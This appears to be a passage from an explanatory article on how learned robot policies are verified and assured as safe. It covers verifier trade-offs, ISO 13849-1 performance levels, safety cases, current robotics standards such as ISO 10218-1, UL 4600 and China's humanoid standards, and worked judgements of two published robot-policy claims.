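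In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues describe a trade-off between the strength of a guarantee and the range of robots it can cover. Methods that divide the world into a finite set of states can prove the most complex specifications, but the researchers call the assumption that these states represent the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". Methods that compute reachable sets have mostly worked on small simulated systems with fairly simple networks, like those in the verification competitions.

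They expect progress to come from carefully weakening current guarantees somewhat in exchange for scale, weaker assumptions about the environment and support for larger policies, because they think certainty about future events is almost never achievable in unstructured places. For long tasks there, they consider probabilistic guarantees over short periods, combined with runtime monitoring, the most feasible approach.

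Probabilistic guarantees seem realistic, but they give verification researchers problems similar to those roboticists face. If researchers estimate a failure probability from samples, readers need to know how many samples they used and where the samples came from. Small risks over short periods also add up over a long task.

### Cheap verdicts and credible ones

In *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues compare about 150 verifiers, meaning anything that scores a robot's behaviour, from a human observer to a formal proof. They call a verifier more available if its verdicts take fewer resources, come earlier in a run or can come more often, and more credible if a high score is stronger evidence that the robot did the task.

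| Who or what judges | Availability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Costly and infrequent | People can be inconsistent |
| A written rule or proof | Cheap once the robot's state is known | The rule, the state estimate or the model may be wrong |
| A trained neural network | Cheap and frequent | It may fail on unfamiliar data |
| The policy's own internal signals | Almost free | They describe the policy, not the outcome |

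The survey concludes that the more readily available families of verifiers are less credible. This is a judgement about broad families, since the survey doesn't score all 150 verifiers on a common scale. Written rules fit the pattern least well. In a simulator, where the exact state is known, a rule is easy to check and can also support a strong guarantee. On a physical robot, the difficulty is in estimating the state.

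How much error is tolerable in a verifier depends on how people use it. When a team uses it to rank finished policies, occasional mistakes may average out. When it supplies the training reward, training will tend to push the policy toward situations in which the verifier is wrong. Occasional mistakes also matter in a runtime monitor, because a single dangerous action that it wrongly approves can hurt somebody.

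Wan and colleagues therefore propose scoring each policy twice, with the verifier used in training and with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. The measure is

gain according to the panel / gain according to the training verifier

If training raises the score from 50% to 80% according to the training verifier but only from 50% to 56% according to the panel, the ratio of the two gains is 0.2, so only a fifth of the apparent improvement appears in the panel's scores. Authors are also asked to report wrong approvals separately from wrong rejections. This is essential for safety because a single accuracy figure counts approving a collision and rejecting a harmless movement as equally bad.

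### Performance levels

Safety standards for machinery rate safety functions, such as stopping the motors when a scanner detects a person. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, defines five performance levels by the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that would prevent the function from working when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
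|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million up to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in a million up to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in 10 million up to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million up to 1 in 10 million |

Engineers don't run a machine for millions of hours to establish these rates. They calculate them from failure data for the components and from how well the design detects and tolerates faults. Suppose the cart's stop circuit fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. The engineers add a second circuit and test both every eight hours. If faults are independent, both circuits fail between tests at a rate of about

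(10⁻⁵)² × 8 = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

But if 2% of faults disable both circuits at once, for instance when water gets into the cabinet, these faults add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The function then reaches level d, and they account for almost all of the remaining risk.

The calculation works because components fail at rates that manufacturers can measure. A policy that overlooks a person in a dark coat is still working as trained, and it may overlook the next person in a dark coat too. A second copy of the network would not help as a backup, because it would make the same mistake.

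A performance level also doesn't show that the engineers chose the right safety function. If the scanner triggers full braking at 1.2 m and every component works, the cart still hits the person on the wet floor, and that collision doesn't count as a dangerous failure of the safety function. ISO 13849-1's software requirements cover how engineers specify, write and test software, but don't yield a failure rate for a neural network. In practice, the scanner, stop circuit and brakes have a performance level, but the learned policy doesn't.

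### Safety cases

A safety case, which some regulators call an assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. It can combine tests, proofs and records of how people work. A simplified safety case for the cart could start from the claim that the cart will not hit a person standing in the warehouse aisles.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
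|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone within 3 m | Tests with different clothing, and a level d rating for the scanner and stop circuit |
| Braking at 3 m stops the cart in time | A proof for speeds up to 2 m/s, delays up to 0.2 s and a deceleration of at least 1 m/s² |
| Every aisle allows 1 m/s² | Brake recordings from each aisle, a cleaning schedule and spill reports |
| Software updates can't disable the stop function | Separate hardware for the policy, and a check before each release |

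If an assessor is 95% sure of each of these four claims, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. The claim about the aisles is the weakest, because it depends on people reporting spills. In the table, the proof supports one line of the argument, and its assumption about deceleration becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report what six British regulatory and assurance bodies said at a workshop in September 2024. The bodies included the Health and Safety Executive and the Civil Aviation Authority. They wanted a safety case to:

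- state its assumptions about the robot and its environment explicitly;
- cover fallback modes as well as normal operation;
- include simulated and physical tests, with trials in restricted areas before wider use;
- show that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other;
- show that human operators can intervene.

The regulators also wanted evidence that the developers had considered several designs and had begun the safety case early. One workshop example was a robot that inspects rooms containing radioactive material. A conventional control system drives it, while a separate software agent checks safety properties and takes corrective action. The designers use formal methods to verify only that agent. The report summarises talks and group discussions about inspection robots, so it shows what these regulators look for but is not binding.

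### The standards in December 2026

ISO 10218-1 is the main international safety standard for industrial robot arms. The current edition, ISO's *Robotics. Safety requirements* (2025), came out on 5 February 2025, and the European version, CEN's *Robotics* (2025), replaced the 2011 edition the following month. The ISO edition treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so whoever adds the gripper and installs the arm has further safety work to do. Its scope excludes household robots, medical robots and service robots in places open to the public.

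Robots that have to balance are getting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, an early version for experts to review, with at least one formal vote to come. It applies to industrial robots that travel on the ground, whether on legs or wheels. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. Its scope excludes some hazards, including those from extreme climates, explosive surroundings and nuclear sites.

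UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision, and its third edition dates from March 2023. It requires developers to write a safety case and lists the topics they must address, but it sets no maximum collision rate. A developer can therefore use statistical bounds or proofs, but must explain in the safety case why they are sufficient.

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is debatable whether this wording covers a network that no longer changes after it leaves the factory. If the policy only steers and a conventional scanner and brake protect people, the requirement should not apply to the policy. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep the policy separate from the safety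 components.

China has gone further in setting performance targets for humanoid robots. Its first six national standards for them take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A robot has to succeed in at least 90% of attempts to pick up rigid objects with one arm, and in at least 85% with soft or fragile ones. The recommended top speed near people is 0.5 m/s. One of the six standards covers simulators, so that different companies can test their robots in the same scenarios.

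A target of 90% means little unless the number of trials is specified. In a ten-trial test, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time has a 38% chance of at least nine successes. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 90%, a robot would need 29 successes in a row. Such targets also measure success rates, and of the figures above, only the speed limit directly reduces harm to people. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft plan for more standards in the period up to 2028, including test methods and safety governance.

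*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concerned physical safety, such as collision avoidance and handling falls, and fewer dealt with standards.

### How each group would judge two published claims

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested policies that use two robot arms to flip a pancake and put it on a plate. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and policy B in 11 of 17. The team calculated an 11% probability that B is the better policy, assuming all success rates were equally likely beforehand.

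Roboticists would find this well reported, because the paper gives the counts and shows at which step each policy failed, but they would still hesitate to call A better. The paper shows that ten times as many runs with the same proportions would settle the question. Careful readers would also want to see the starting positions, which the paper shows for its other tasks but not for this one.

Because the claim has no environment model, a verification researcher would treat it as a statement about further runs under the same conditions. If the team picked the starting positions by hand, as it did for some other tasks, it is unclear which distribution the 11% refers to. Policy A failed three times, so the stronger claim that it always serves the pancake is false.

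A safety assessor would have little interest in the number of pancakes served, but the same table also records collisions: none in 18 runs for policy A, two in 17 for B, and none in 23 for a third policy, C. The 95% upper limits on the collision rate are therefore 15.3% for A and 12.2% for C. Policy C has the lowest limit but is also the least useful, since it served the pancake only four times. The assessor would still want to know what stops the arms when somebody reaches for the pancake, and the paper's trials were not designed to test this.

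Thumm and Althoff's work is an example of a proof. As Wan and colleagues describe it, a learned policy moves a robot arm next to a person in simulation, and a safety layer permits each action only if the arm can still come to a complete stop before the person can enter its range. Otherwise the layer stops the arm. If stopping takes 0.3 seconds and the model's maximum hand speed is 2 m/s, the arm must begin to stop while the person's hand is still at least 0.6 m outside its range.

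Verification researchers would like this claim because it holds for every policy, however large. They would check the assumed speed of the person, the longest stopping time and the accuracy of the measured positions. They would also look closely at the specification, which rules out a moving arm hitting the person but allows the person to walk into a stationary arm.

Roboticists would point out that the simulated people were recordings, which don't react to the arm. They would ask for hardware tests, and for figures on how often the arm stops and how much work it still gets done.

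A safety assessor would recognise the design, because industrial robots already use separate functions that slow or stop them when somebody comes near. The assessor would ask for the failure rate of the whole chain, from the sensor to the brakes. The stop circuit and brakes together might fail dangerously 3 times in 10 million hours, while the camera system that tracks the person might lose them once in 1,000 hours without detecting the error. The complete function would then fail about once in 1,000 hours, ten times as often as even level a allows. The proof can't improve this figure because it assumes the person's position is correct. A certified laser scanner would fail less often, but one that scans a single plane near the floor detects legs and would miss a hand reaching across the table. The engineers would have to add another sensor, enlarge the stopping distance or put up a fence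 before the assessor could accept the proof as part of a safety case.
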